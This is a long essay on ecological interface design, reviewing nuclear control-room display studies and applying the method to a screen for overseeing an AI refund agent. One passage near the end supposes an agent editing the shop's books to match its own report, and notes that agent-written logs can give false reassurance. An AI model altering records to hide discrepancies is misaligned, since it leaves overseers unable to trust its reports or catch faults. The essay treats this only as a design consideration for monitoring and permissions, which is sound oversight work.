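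- Skill-based behaviour is practised movement that needs little conscious attention, such as following a moving pointer with a mouse.
- Rule-based behaviour links a familiar cue to an action, such as opening the feed valve when the level is low.
- Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of how the system works.

Reasoning is slow and takes effort, but people need it in unfamiliar situations. Seeing is faster, and its errors tend to be smaller. In an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, which Vicente and Rasmussen describe, people judged sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. Those who calculated were exactly right more often, but their answers varied more than ten times as much because some of their errors were extreme.

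People also tend to trust a display even when it's incomplete. Vicente and Rasmussen cite a study in which control engineers often treated a process as if it had the same structure as the screen. In another, people who estimated the causes of a failure from a diagram tended to neglect the causes it omitted, and so did technical experts. An incomplete display can therefore mislead people as well as leave them uninformed.

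The operators at Three Mile Island relied on the rule that a high level in the pressurizer meant there was enough water. The rule had usually worked, and nothing in the level reading showed that the rule no longer applied. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that the display should have shown the operators directly that the coolant had reached its boiling point.

Their method has a design principle for each kind of behaviour. To support skills, operators should act directly on the display, and the display should group small elements into larger ones, as practised movements combine. To support rules, each constraint should have its own visual cue that always means the same thing. To support reasoning, the display should show the whole abstraction hierarchy, so that operators don't have to keep the plant's workings in their heads.

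Vicente and Rasmussen applied all three to DURESS. The operator sets a valve by dragging a pointer along its scale, and the display shows the flow through the valve beside the setting. If a valve is set to open but has no flow, its line must be blocked somewhere. The lamp at Three Mile Island showed only the command, so operators could not compare it with the result.

The mass balance display looks like a funnel. A bar at the top shows the water entering, a bar at the bottom shows the water leaving, and a line joins their ends. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical. If more water leaves than enters, the bottom bar is wider and the line slopes, showing that the level should be falling. The slope shows how fast the level should change, and the level itself appears at the side.

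With the leak, the top bar is slightly longer than the bottom one, so the line leans as though the tank were filling, but the level stays still. The line also leans this way whenever someone fills the tank on purpose, so the operator has to notice that the level isn't rising to match. The mismatch could be hard to spot, because if 5 kg a second makes a bar 10 cm long, the ends of the two bars would be only 4 mm apart. A designer could make the fault more obvious by drawing the level predicted from the flow meter readings next to the measured one.

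Another graphic links energy to temperature with a line that runs from the energy scale to a diagonal, then down to the temperature scale. The diagonal tilts when the amount of water changes, so the temperature shifts even if the energy stays the same. An operator can see that it makes sense to steady the water level before adjusting the heater.

DURESS is a laboratory simulation, but engineers have also used the approach for real plants. In *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, Kwok (2007) analysed part of the Swedish plant Forsmark 3 and used the results to build displays for a full simulator. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed applications of the framework since 1992 and found that not everyone follows it in the same way.

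Even a display that follows every principle has limits. Designers can show only the constraints that they know about and can measure or calculate from other measurements. Operators may overlook or misread what is on the screen. Some faults also leave all the displayed constraints intact. For example, a little cleaning fluid in the tank would make the water unsafe to drink but barely change the mass and energy balances. The display would reveal the contamination only if the analysts had included clean water among the plant's purposes and found a way to measure it. The method is therefore much better at revealing faults with unforeseen causes than faults that affect a purpose the analysts left out.

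### Physical laws and people's intentions

The tank is an easy case because water can't vanish. Rasmussen distinguished causal domains, which follow physical laws, from intentional domains, which depend on people's aims, rules and agreements. He saw these as the ends of a scale, and most workplaces fall in between.

A hospital pharmacy has some of each. The doses delivered should equal the total given to patients, thrown away and still on the shelf. If they don't, something is wrong, even if nobody knows what. But no equation determines whether a particular patient should receive the drug. That depends on the doctor's judgement, the hospital's policy and what the patient wants, and two competent doctors may disagree.

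Constraints that come from people's intentions are harder to display. People can change them overnight or make a justified exception, so a broken rule is not always a fault. The reasons for an exception may exist only in someone's head, where sensors can't measure them. Designers can still include such rules in an abstraction hierarchy, and Vicente and Rasmussen list organisational and legal policies among the possible sources of constraints. They also mention that users very much liked a library search system built on similar ideas, but they call the method's usefulness outside process control "an open question".

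Money falls between the two. A ledger balances because of accounting rules rather than physical laws, but the rules are strict enough that the online shop can compare refunds paid with refunds owed, much as an operator compares water in with water out. The shop can't tell from the payment totals whether a customer deserved a refund, because that depends on policy.

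## What experiments with plant operators found

If Vicente and Rasmussen's theory is right, displaying a plant's constraints should help operators most during events that no procedure covers. Researchers began testing this around 1990 with small simulations, and later with licensed operators in full replicas of nuclear control rooms.

### From two tanks to a petrochemical plant

*Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* (Vicente, 1991) describes an early experiment on DURESS, the simulated pair of heated tanks. The experiment compared a display that showed only the equipment and its settings with an ecological display that also showed functions, such as the balances of mass and energy. Novices and experts in the physics of heat and flow watched the simulation run, then diagnosed what had happened and recalled the state of the system.

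Vicente tested recall because experts remember meaningful situations in their own field especially well. A chess master can rebuild a position from a real game after a glance, but does little better than a beginner when the pieces are placed at random. A display that fits experts' understanding of a plant should therefore help them remember a plausible event. Vicente concluded that the ecological display fitted that understanding better than the physical display did. But recall and diagnosis are only part of an operator's job, and the experiment did not test whether the ecological display would help anyone run the tanks better.

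In a six-month study, *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, people operated DURESS II, a later version of the DURESS plant simulation. They started it up, tuned it, shut it down, and dealt with both routine and unusual faults. One group had an ecological display and the other had a more traditional diagram of pipes and instruments. Individuals differed a great deal, but overall the group with the ecological display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them faster.

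In *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, Jamieson (2007) compared a plant's current displays with two ecological ones, using professional operators and an industrial simulator. One ecological display drew on work domain analysis alone. The other, which Jamieson, Miller and colleagues (2007) describe in *Integrating Task- and Work Domain-Based Work Analyses in Ecological Interface Design*, also drew on an analysis of the operators' tasks.

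Operators finished the trials sooner and took fewer control actions with either ecological display than with the current displays. But only the ecological display that included task information also improved their diagnoses and performance scores. This fits poorly with the theory, since a display of constraints is meant to support the kind of reasoning used to diagnose faults.

Ecological displays have also done well outside process control. *Integrated System Design* lists controlled experiments in their favour from neonatal intensive care, aviation and network management, among other fields.

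### Six crews at Halden

The Halden Reactor Project in Norway has a simulator that closely copies a working 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor. In this type of plant, the reactor boils water, the steam drives a turbine, and a condenser turns the steam back into water for the reactor. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues used the simulator for what they describe as the first evaluation of ecological displays with professional operators in a realistic nuclear control room (*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, 2008).

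Six licensed crews came from a plant identical to the simulated one. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The researchers had built ecological displays only for the turbine side, so their results concern six turbine operators. They compared three types of display:

- Traditional displays were computer versions of the plant's original wall panels, drawn as mimic displays.
- Advanced displays kept those diagrams but added small trend charts and other graphics that process experts had chosen.
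- Ecological displays followed from a work domain analysis. One of them had scales for heat lost and heat gained.

The alarms and the method of taking control actions were the same for all three.

Each crew worked through six scenarios over two days. The plant's procedures could resolve the disturbances in three of them but not in the other three. Every crew used each type of display twice, once with a procedure to follow and once without.

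A scenario began with a detection phase of five to ten minutes, before any alarm. The researchers then froze the simulator while the operators rated their workload. The first alarm came within a minute of the restart and started the mitigation phase, which usually lasted 30 to 40 minutes.

Process experts had listed beforehand what a good operator would do in each scenario, with each item worth 0 to 3 points. During the runs, one expert scored the items based on what the operators said and did and how the plant responded. An operator's score was the average over the items. "Detection" is a slightly misleading name for what improved, because the score measured how well people worked while monitoring the plant before an alarm, not just how soon they noticed a fault.

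The analysis tested whether the scores depended on the display, the existence of a procedure, the phase, or some combination of these. In the table, F is the ratio of the variation linked to a factor to the variation expected by chance, and p is the probability of an F at least that large if the factor had no effect.

| Question | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Did the type of display matter on average? | 0.99 | 0.41 |
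| Did its effect depend on whether a procedure applied? | 1.97 | 0.19 |
| Did its effect depend on the phase? | 8.09 | Below 0.01 |
| Did its effect depend on the procedure and the phase together? | 6.08 | 0.02 |

In scenarios without a procedure, the ecological displays had a marked advantage before the first alarm. The displays differed negligibly when a procedure applied or once the alarm had sounded. This three-way interaction, F(2,9) = 6.08, explained 12% of the variance in the scores.

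### How much weight the Halden result can bear

Lau and colleagues expected ecological displays to be better throughout the scenarios without procedures, but they found no reliable evidence of that (p = 0.19). The evidence for the advantage before the alarm comes from six runs, one for each crew, with detection phases of no more than ten minutes. The researchers saw this advantage in a graph of the average scores, and they report no separate test comparing the ecological displays with the other two in that condition.

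The expert who scored the runs could presumably see which display each crew was using. The researchers defend using a single scorer by citing earlier work in which experts' live ratings agreed well with one another and with recorded data. The scorer had co-written the reports they cite for the advanced displays, so any bias would not obviously have favoured the ecological ones.

The adjustment for workload is harder to judge. Operators rated how difficult each phase was, for example because information was missing or they had several tasks at once. The researchers statistically removed the effect of these ratings from the performance scores, to separate problem-solving from the amount of work. But the displays seem to have changed the workload, since workload ratings were better with both the advanced and the ecological displays than with the traditional ones. If a display helps people perform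 well by making the work easier, the adjustment removes that benefit from the scores. It can also distort the comparison in less predictable ways. The paper gives only the adjusted scores.

The ecological displays were probably at a disadvantage because the crews had only seven hours of training, six on the first day and one on the second, whereas the traditional displays reproduced panels from their own kind of plant. The crews still needed the traditional displays for everything outside the turbine side, so the study tested a mixture of the two. The researchers point out that a real plant would probably introduce ecological displays in the same piecemeal way.

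These limits leave the detection result plausible but uncertain. The mitigation result is even less certain, because the study found no gain but, with six crews, could easily have missed a moderate one.

### Why the advantage ended with the alarm

Lau and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, dealing with a disturbance involves less problem-solving than recognising it. Once operators have settled on a plan, much of the remaining work consists of familiar control actions, even if the event as a whole is unfamiliar. Second, the ecological displays gave operators no new way to act. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted operators to act directly on the graphics, but the operators at Halden used the same controls with every display.

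The alarms may also have mattered, because every crew got the same ones. The first alarm could have alerted the crews with traditional displays to a problem that the crews with ecological displays had already begun to suspect. If so, the ecological displays gave their users a head start that the scores for the next half hour did not reflect.

A head start could still be valuable. An operator who notices falling pressure ten minutes early may be able to prevent an alarm. The scenarios at Halden weren't a good test of this, because each one went on to an alarm and a long mitigation phase. The scores also compared the operators' actions with an ideal solution and didn't directly measure the effect on the plant. Lau and colleagues recommend that later studies use other measures, such as system efficiency.

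The six-month DURESS II study did find that participants compensated for faults faster. They had far longer to learn their display than the crews at Halden, and a much simpler system to control. Either difference might explain why they did better at correcting faults.

### What the operators understood

The same research programme measured situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Catherine Burns and others on the team reported an advantage for ecological displays in events the plant wasn't designed for, where operators couldn't rely on procedures. They found no advantage in events within the design, according to *Application of Ecological Interface Design in NPP Operator Support System*, a short review by Anokhin, Ivkin and Dorokhovich (2017).

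Kwok, another member of the team, gave a more cautious account of the experiment. She measured the operators' situation awareness in three ways, one of them based on their self-ratings, and found it moderate to good. Operators new to the ecological displays had awareness "comparable" to that of operators using traditional ones. She expected it to improve with enough training and experience.

Both accounts could be right, since an advantage limited to events without procedures can disappear in an overall comparison. The situation awareness and performance results agree, but they came from the same small group of operators, so they aren't independent confirmation.

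Later studies point the same way but are also small. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2012), in *Empirical research on an ecological interface design for improving situation awareness*, trained three experienced operators to use an ecological display for the reactor side of a Korean team's simulated plant. The operators' situation awareness was better with mimic displays plus the ecological display than with mimic displays alone. The comparison can't separate the benefit of showing constraints from the benefit of having an extra display.

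Xu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Design and evaluation of ecological interface for Feedwater Deaerating Tank*, repeated the three-way comparison of traditional, advanced and ecological displays for equipment that removes dissolved gases from a plant's water. In their test with six operators, situation awareness during unexpected events was significantly higher with the ecological display.

Later that year, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ecological interface design and evaluation for feedwater dearating system in NPPs*, also reported faster and more accurate responses. But their ten participants were volunteers with relevant knowledge, and the evaluation relied partly on participants' own ratings.

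Nuclear operators may soon depend more on their displays. In new reactor designs, they will have few physical cues to abnormal conditions and will rely entirely on how clearly the displays show the plant's state, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*.

### Controlling the water level at Leningrad

In a Russian trial, *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity*, Anokhin and Ivkin tested whether an ecological display could help people both recognise a disturbance and correct it. They built the display for the drum-separators of the Leningrad nuclear plant, vessels in which steam for the turbine separates from water that returns to the reactor. If the water level goes too high or too low, the plant automatically cuts its power or shuts down.

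The level is difficult to control by hand. When it falls, the natural response is to add feedwater, but this is much colder than the mixture in the vessel and makes it shrink, so the level may fall further. If the operator then adds still more water, the level can rise past the upper limit, because the extra water heats up after one pass through the reactor.

The display compares the steam leaving the vessel with the water supplied to it, using two bars joined by a line, as in the DURESS display. A second, vertical line marks how much feedwater would restore the balance. The display also plots the level for the past three minutes and a forecast for the next three. If the level approaches a limit, a counter shows how long the operator has to act.

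Six licensed operators did four exercises and three realistic scenarios in a full copy of the control room, first with the conventional instruments and then with the ecological display. In the exercises, they only had to steady the water level, without identifying the cause. Across 42 pairs of runs, they made their first response sooner with the ecological display in 92% of cases and finished sooner in about 80%. They triggered the plant's automatic protection eight times with the conventional instruments, including four full shutdowns, and twice with the ecological display, with no full shutdowns.

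These differences are large but hard to interpret. The operators always used the ecological display on their second attempt at a task, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Some may also have come from having the information in one place. With the conventional instruments, operators kept walking between the control desk and panels at the back, and stopped acting while they read the meters. A compact mimic display at the desk might have saved some of that time too.

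The advantage shrank in scenarios where the automatic level controller failed. Operators saw the controller's commands but had no direct sign that the commands were wrong, so they took over only once the water was out of balance. Anokhin and Ivkin suggest adding a graphic that makes it easier to see when the controller's commands don't match the behaviour of the water. People can be slow to recognise a failure in the automation when the display shows only the process it runs.

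Anokhin and Ivkin also noticed a danger in showing the operator a target. If the feedwater flow was far too low, raising it straight to the balance point could set off the swing in water level that the display was supposed to prevent. The forecast would show the swing coming, but an operator in a hurry might ignore it. They proposed another line showing an intermediate target, so that the operator would raise the flow in steps.

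Anokhin and colleagues later reported that tests at a second plant, Smolensk, also supported the display. But their paper gives the same percentages and error rates as the Leningrad paper, so it offers little separate evidence of how large the benefit was at Smolensk. They also found that most operators were sceptical of ecological displays. The most experienced operators were especially sceptical, yet they handled complex situations more efficiently with these displays. A preference survey alone would probably have led the plants to reject the display.

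### Pairing constraints with tasks

The evidence that displays help operators correct problems is strongest for displays that include some information about what to do. Jamieson's operators made better diagnoses and scored higher when the designers added task information. The Leningrad display, which helped people restore the water level, showed a target for the flow. At Halden, where the researchers found no gain in mitigation, the ecological displays were based on work domain analysis and the controls stayed the same. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that task information caused the better results, but it's a reasonable explanation.

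It also fits the fact that a broken balance, like the one in the leaking tank, gives an operator a reason to investigate but not a next step. An operator who tries to restore the numbers whenever a constraint is broken may act too sharply, as Anokhin and Ivkin feared.

This is why the Halden researchers recommend pairing ecological displays with task-based displays. A task-based display shows the readings and steps an operator needs for a particular job, such as starting a pump. When a procedure applies, the task-based display can guide the operator through it, and the ecological display can show whether the steps are having the intended effect. If the procedure stops fitting the situation, the operator can still see the state of the plant on the ecological display, which doesn't depend on the procedure.

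Designers can work out what information a task-based display should show by interviewing operators. In *Looking for situation awareness in nuclear power plant*, Yao, Lu and colleagues asked experienced operators about their goals when running a deaerator and worked out what the operators needed to know for each goal. The researchers did not test a display built on the results.

Anokhin and colleagues warn that with a second kind of display, operators would constantly have to switch their attention between two ways of reading the plant, and might apply the habits of one to the other. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) concludes from a small set of real events at nuclear plants that mismatches in meaning between displays and procedures have become a central source of human error risk in digital control rooms. If a procedure refers to a valve's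 position but the ecological display shows only the balance that the valve affects, the operator has to translate between them during an emergency.

Pairing is also limited in unforeseen events, where ecological displays seem most useful. A task-based display can then offer only actions that limit the damage whatever the cause, such as reducing the reactor's power. For the refund agent's operator, the equivalent would be a pause button next to the two totals that no longer match.

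## Applying the method to an AI agent

A work domain analysis starts by drawing a boundary between the work and whoever does it. In a power plant this is fairly easy, because the tanks and pipes are the work and the operator stands outside them. An AI agent is harder to place because it judges claims and sends payments, as a clerk would, but is also a machine that can break, as a pump can. An analyst who counts the agent as part of the work will end up with a different display from one who counts it as a worker.

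The method can be applied to systems other than industrial plants. *Work Domain Analysis*, by Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, works through its steps for an ordinary home. *Examining the Interface Design of Tidyverse* (2025) applies ecological interface design to a family of software packages for data analysis. For the package that draws charts, it treats the rules for composing a chart as the work domain. It also stresses that the designer must set the domain's boundary before designing anything.

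### Where the agent goes in the model

The simplest choice is to leave the automation out of the analysis. The analyst describes the money, goods and claims, and works out what must be true of them no matter who settles the claims. The resulting hierarchy stays valid if the shop switches to another language model or gives the job back to its staff, since paying a customer twice makes the same totals wrong whether an agent or a clerk does it. But the hierarchy doesn't show what the agent is doing or may do next. Such an omission caused problems in the Leningrad trial, where operators were slow to notice that the automatic level controller had failed.

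Another choice is to model the automation as a second system. Mazaeva and Bisantz (2007), in *On the representation of automation using a work domain analysis*, drew one abstraction hierarchy for a camera and another for its automated components. The second hierarchy showed which parts of the automation do the controlling and how they serve its purposes. They also drew a decision ladder, which is a diagram of the steps between noticing something and acting on it, to show how the automation's actions alternate with the photographer's. The two kinds of diagram gave different information, and Mazaeva and Bisantz concluded that a control task analysis (the decision ladder) alone would miss things the user needs.

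For the refund agent, the second hierarchy would contain functions such as planning and remembering, and parts such as the model, the prompt and the tools. This hierarchy is mostly for the developer, who has to diagnose and repair the agent. The operator needs only a little of it, such as whether the agent is running and which payments it has in progress.

A third approach keeps a single hierarchy of the work and shades the functions that the automation performs. Its inventors tried it on two kinds of automated financial trading. In basket trading, software shortlists stocks and prepares a batch of orders a few times a day, and the trader decides whether to send them. In trend-following trading, an algorithm watches prices and places its own orders within milliseconds. The same hierarchy fits both. Its top level contains the purposes of making a profit and staying within the law. The levels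 below contain principles such as supply and demand and the flow of capital, then buying and selling, then the accounts and orders, and finally prices, volumes and times.

Only the shading differs between basket trading and trend-following trading. In basket trading, the trader is responsible for everything on the top two levels. In trend-following trading, the algorithm pursues profit and balances gains against losses, while the trader is responsible for the legal and ethical limits. The trader can stop the algorithm but can't change its criteria while it runs. The shading shows a designer what a person would have to take over if the automation stopped. The study only modelled the trading, using published descriptions and conversations with traders at one software company, and didn't test a display.

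A single hierarchy can become crowded when automation works on several problems at once. *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, therefore gives each control problem its own hierarchy and nests the hierarchies. For a system of small drones, the problems ranged from keeping one aircraft in the air to completing a mission. Nested hierarchies might also suit an agent that hands parts of its task to other agents. The shop's agent works alone on one kind of task, so one hierarchy of the work, with shading, should be enough.

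### A hierarchy that describes the agent

Simões-Marques (2026) has already proposed ecological interface design for AI agents, in *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, to address two problems. Users lack continuous feedback about an agent's state and actions, which he calls the open-loop gap. They also overestimate how well they understand and control the agent, which he calls the metacognitive gap. He would replace the usual "processing" bar with a live map of how the agent has broken down its goal. The agent would stop at checkpoints to have its sub-goals approved before acting on them, and the display would show how certain the agent was about the alternatives.

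The map has four levels. Here they are with the refund agent's double payment filled in:

| Level | Content in Simões-Marques's hierarchy | One of the 20 double payments |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | The person's high-level intent | Refund valid returns promptly |
| Abstract function | Planning and causal models | Check the claim, pay it, try again if the payment fails |
| Generalised function | The tools and actions used | Two calls to the refund tool |
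| Physical form | Data flows and code | A request, a timeout, a second request, a confirmation |

None of the rows shows the $50 that the customer should not have received, because all four levels describe the agent. An operator who checked each link from top to bottom would approve, because the retry serves the plan and the plan serves the intent. In Vicente and Rasmussen's method, the levels describe the thing acted on, which for the shop means money, goods and claims.

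Simões-Marques's map would help with a different kind of failure, in which the agent misreads its instructions. If the agent took "valid returns" to include kettles sent back a year late, the operator could spot the mistake in its sub-goals before any money was paid out. But he reports no test of the map. His checkpoints would also be a burden at 400 claims a day, unless the agent presented its sub-goals once for the whole batch.

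Existing products concentrate on the agent too. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) lists "visible thoughts, plans, and actions" among the design patterns it found in them. People who run several agents at once often lack even that. In *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, one researcher mentions having seven agent terminals open in parallel, and his colleague Laurynas Adomaitis says such an interface "visualizes nothing". Adomaitis wants to see the agents, including how far each has got and how they relate to one another. He has explored modelling the interface on strategy games, in which a player can group, stop and start units on a map.

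*Software as Content* (2026) deals more directly with the work itself. It criticizes chat because the conversation doesn't represent the state of the task, so users have to keep track of it in their heads. It compares chat with the old command line, where users had to remember which files existed, and argues for an interface that displays the objects and what users can do with them. For the refund agent, those objects would be claims and payments.

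### The refund work, level by level

Suppose that the shop's warehouse scans each returned item on arrival, and that the shop keeps a list of claims with the amount accepted for each. The hierarchy of the work then looks like this:

| Level | The shop's returns | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Customers promptly receive what the shop owes them, and the shop pays no more than that | The shop's manager sets the purposes |
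| Abstract function | Balances of money, goods and claims; similar customers get similar treatment | Nobody |
| Generalised function | Receiving goods, judging claims, paying refunds, recovering overpayments | Warehouse staff receive, the agent judges and pays, the operator recovers |
| Physical function | Order database, warehouse scanner, claims list, payment service, bank account | Each system runs automatically |
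| Physical form | Individual claims, amounts, dates and account numbers | The systems store them |

The agent appears only in the last column, which serves the same purpose as the shading. That column also shows a weakness in the shop's arrangements before anything goes wrong. The agent handles individual claims and the payment service carries out individual requests, but nobody checks whether the money adds up overall.

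The bottom two levels need some interpretation because a refund has no physical parts. "Physical function" covers what each system can do. For example, the payment service can make, report and reverse a payment, but it can't determine whether a customer deserved one. "Physical form" covers the individual records, much as the trading analysis put prices, volumes and times at the bottom of its hierarchy.

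The links between levels work as they do in the tank. The agent sends a $50 payment to refund a customer, and the shop pays refunds to give customers what it owes them. A payment serves that purpose only if it belongs to an accepted claim that is still unpaid. The second payment to the same customer belongs to no such claim, so it serves no purpose in the hierarchy, however sensible the agent's reason for sending it.

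### Deriving the balance

The money balance follows from the two purposes. If the shop pays every accepted return once and in full, then at any moment each accepted return is either paid or waiting for payment. In symbols:

A = P − V + W

A is the value of the returns accepted so far, P is the money paid out, V is any overpayment the shop has recovered, and W is the value of accepted claims still waiting. The waiting claims play the part of the water in the tank, since accepting a return adds to them and paying one draws them down. The quantity to watch is the gap:

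G = P − V + W − A

G is zero when everything is in order. On the evening of the double payments, nothing is waiting and the shop has recovered nothing, so G = $21,000 − $20,000 = $1,000. Once the operator recovers the money, V rises to $1,000 and G returns to zero.

During the day, the waiting claims matter. Say that by mid-morning the shop has accepted 70 claims worth $3,500. The agent has settled 60 of them, three of them twice, and ten are waiting:

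| Quantity | Mid-morning |
|---|---|
| Accepted (A) | $3,500 |
| Paid (P) | $3,150 |
| Recovered (V) | $0 |
| Waiting (W) | $500 |
| Gap (G) | $150 |

An operator who saw only the first two figures would find nothing wrong, because the shop has paid out less than it has accepted. The $150 appears only when the operator adds in the waiting claims. If the agent paid each claim as soon as the shop accepted it, no claims would be waiting and two totals would be enough.

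Totals can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the agent pays 20 customers twice and marks another 20 as settled without paying them. If each claim is for $50, G is zero, although 20 people have received $50 too much and 20 have received nothing. The screen should therefore show the same comparison for each claim and add up overpayments and underpayments separately. In this case, each would total $1,000.

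### Why each trace looks sensible

None of this is visible in the traces. Of the 400 traces, 380 contain a claim, a check, a payment and a confirmation. The other 20 also contain a timeout and a retry, and each ends with a confirmation. An operator who read them all could easily conclude that the agent had recovered from 20 minor network problems.

*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) uses the term "operational ambiguity" for cases where different histories look identical through a tool's interface but call for different next steps. A payment request that times out is one example. The agent should resend the payment only if the first request never arrived, but neither the agent nor anyone reading its trace can tell whether it did. The interface can remove the ambiguity by exposing evidence that distinguishes the histories, or by making the next step safe in both. An idempotency key makes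 it safe to resend the payment, and adding one is the developer's responsibility. The evidence is in the payment service's ledger, which the agent can check and the operator can see if the screen shows it.

The ledger confirms what the shop paid, but the balance also depends on A, which the agent determines by deciding which returns to accept. If it wrongly accepted a claim for a kettle that never came back, A and P would both rise by $50 and the gap would stay at zero. To catch that error, the screen must also show the goods balance, which compares accepted returns with items scanned at the warehouse. Neither balance shows whether a scratched kettle qualified for a refund, so somebody would have to inspect the kettle.

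### What the operator's screen would carry

Each signal in the table below follows from something in the hierarchy, apart from the last two, which concern the agent and the data.

| Signal | Source | What a mismatch or change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, paid, recovered and waiting, with the gap | Claims list, payment service, bank | Double, missing or wrong payments |
| Claims with too much or too little paid | The same records, matched by claim number | Which customers the fault affects |
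| Claims received, against those settled, refused, waiting or passed to a person | Website form and claims list | The agent has dropped some claims |
| Returns accepted, against items scanned | Claims list and warehouse scanner | Refunds for goods that never arrived |
| Payments with an unknown outcome | Payment service | Trouble that may not yet have cost anything |
| Age of the oldest unpaid claim | Claims list | Refunds are no longer prompt |
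| Share of claims refused, beside the usual share | Claims list and past records | Different claims, a new policy or poor judgement |
| Agent running or paused, its spending limit, its requests in progress | The software that runs the agent | What could still happen |
| Time of each source's last update | Each source | The balances may be out of date |

The gap would be the largest figure on the main screen. The operator could follow the hierarchy down by selecting the gap to see the claims behind it, then selecting a claim to see its payments. The trace could be one step below the payments, for anyone who wants to know why the agent did something. The prompt, the model's settings and its stated reasoning would not appear on the main screen.

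The share of claims refused is a weaker signal than the others because no equation determines what it should be. If the agent usually refuses 8% of claims and today refuses 20%, it may be applying the policy incorrectly, or a batch of customers may have missed the deadline. The change is a reason for the operator to read a few of the refusals.

### The argument for carrying the method over

The refund screen looks promising on paper, but an invented shop with a bank ledger is a favourable case. The general argument that ecological displays would help people supervise AI agents rests on four premises:

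1. The work has constraints that hold whatever the agent does.
2. Something other than the agent measures the quantities in those constraints.
3. Harmful failures break a constraint while there is still time to act.
4. Operators who see a broken constraint respond correctly.

If all four hold for some kind of work, a screen like the shop's should help its operator limit the damage from unforeseen failures. Each can fail separately, and some kinds of work satisfy only one or two.

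### Work with nothing to balance

People also use agents for research and writing, where nothing is conserved the way money is. An agent that drafts a speech turns notes into paragraphs, and no relation between the two determines whether the speech is good. The same difficulty arises with Baum and colleagues' secretary agent, which declines meetings.

Parts of open-ended work do have constraints. In a research report, every quotation should match its source, every reference should exist, the figures in the text should agree with those in the tables, and the agent should stay within its budget. Software could check these constraints while the agent writes and catch errors such as an invented source or a miscopied number. But a report could pass every check and still be worthless because it answered the wrong question, so a reader would still need to judge its quality.

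Goals can also change during a task. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) describes military and emergency operations in which workers' goals change and they alter or discard their plans as conditions shift. Similarly, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that everyday users' criteria for a correct answer changed as they checked an agent's work.

A constraint can still hold after the goal changes, provided that someone updates the system. Suppose that at midday, with 200 claims left, the manager decides to refund $5 of postage on each, which adds $1,000 to what the shop owes. The balance still works if the accepted amounts include the postage. If the manager tells only the agent about the new rule, the screen will show a $1,000 gap by evening, as it did for the double payments, even though nothing is wrong.

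Changes in equipment are less of a problem for the method than changes in purpose. Duez and Vicente (2005), in *Ecological interface design and computer network management*, tested the method on more dynamic work than earlier studies had, because devices constantly join and leave a network. A new device changes the network's components but not its purpose. But when a person discovers what they want while the agent is producing drafts, the purpose at the top of the hierarchy changes, so the designer has nothing stable to display there.

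*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* also questions the division of labour behind this approach. It argues that in unpredictable settings, people and AI systems will have to share tasks and swap them as circumstances change, and that it isn't enough for one to monitor the other. That would make the operator's role less distinct, but a picture of the work would be just as useful. The Delft thesis proposes that the person and the automation work from the same representation of the constraints. The shop could do this fairly easily by having its agent read the money balance before every retry.

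### Who keeps the records

Most early experiments with ecological displays assumed good instruments. A later experiment compared an ecological display with a conventional piping-and-instrumentation diagram, each with either a full set of sensors or barely enough. With the full set, people who used the ecological display diagnosed failures best. With the minimal set, their performance fell much further than that of people who used the diagram. They ended up slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

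A likely reason is that losing a flow meter removes only one number from a diagram but stops a mass balance from working.

Noisy sensors seem to do less harm than missing ones. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, gradually added noise to some sensors in a later version of the DURESS simulation. At every noise level, people using the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster than people using the other display. But the two experiments measured different things, and someone can bring a tank to the right temperature quickly without being able to say which part has failed.

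Operators of AI agents also lack instruments, and the agent often writes the records they do have. It marks the claim as settled, closes the ticket and summarises the day. A shop that built its screen from the agent's log would see $20,000 accepted, $20,000 paid and a gap of zero, whether or not the shop had paid the claims. The operator would then be worse off than with no balance at all, because the reassurance would be unfounded.

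Many workplaces have other records. The payment service records what it paid, a mail server logs which messages left, and a version-control system stores every change to a program. These records are independent because the agent can't edit them. An agent that could edit the shop's books might notice that they disagreed with its report and change them to match. A designer who wants to display a balance therefore has to decide on the agent's permissions as well as the screen's design.

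### Failures that leave every balance intact

Suppose the refund agent sends a customer another customer's name, address and order history. Refunds still go to the right people in the right amounts, the goods still match the claims, and every figure on the screen stays normal.

The hierarchy above omitted this because it listed only two purposes, both about what the shop owes. If the analyst adds a third, keeping customers' details private, then information about a customer should go only to that customer and to staff who need it. Software could compare the names, addresses and order numbers in each outgoing message with the recipient's, but it would miss a message that described another customer's order without using those details.

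Operators also need to see a fault in time to act on it. If the shop settles its 400 claims over eight hours, the double payments cost it about $125 an hour, most of which is recoverable. An operator could catch the fault after the first $50 if the payment record updates at once, but if the record arrives overnight, the loss would reach $1,000 before the gap appeared. A leaked message can't be taken back, so by the time a display shows the breach, that customer has already been harmed and the operator can protect only the next one. The same goes for a single payment large enough to empty the account. A display therefore suits losses that build up gradually and can be reversed. For the others, the shop needs a barrier that holds the action until a person or a program has checked it, and that check can use the same constraint.

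### From seeing the problem to acting on it

Even a clear signal doesn't guarantee a good response. An air traffic experiment at Delft University of Technology provides some of the closest evidence, because its participants supervised automation that made decisions. Sixteen students and staff, none of them professional controllers, watched simulated traffic while software proposed headings and speeds for individual aircraft. The software carried out each proposal unless the person intervened within 30 seconds. Everyone had an ecological display that showed which speeds and directions would bring an aircraft into conflict with another. Half could also select a danger zone to highlight the aircraft that caused it, or point to an aircraft to highlight its zone.

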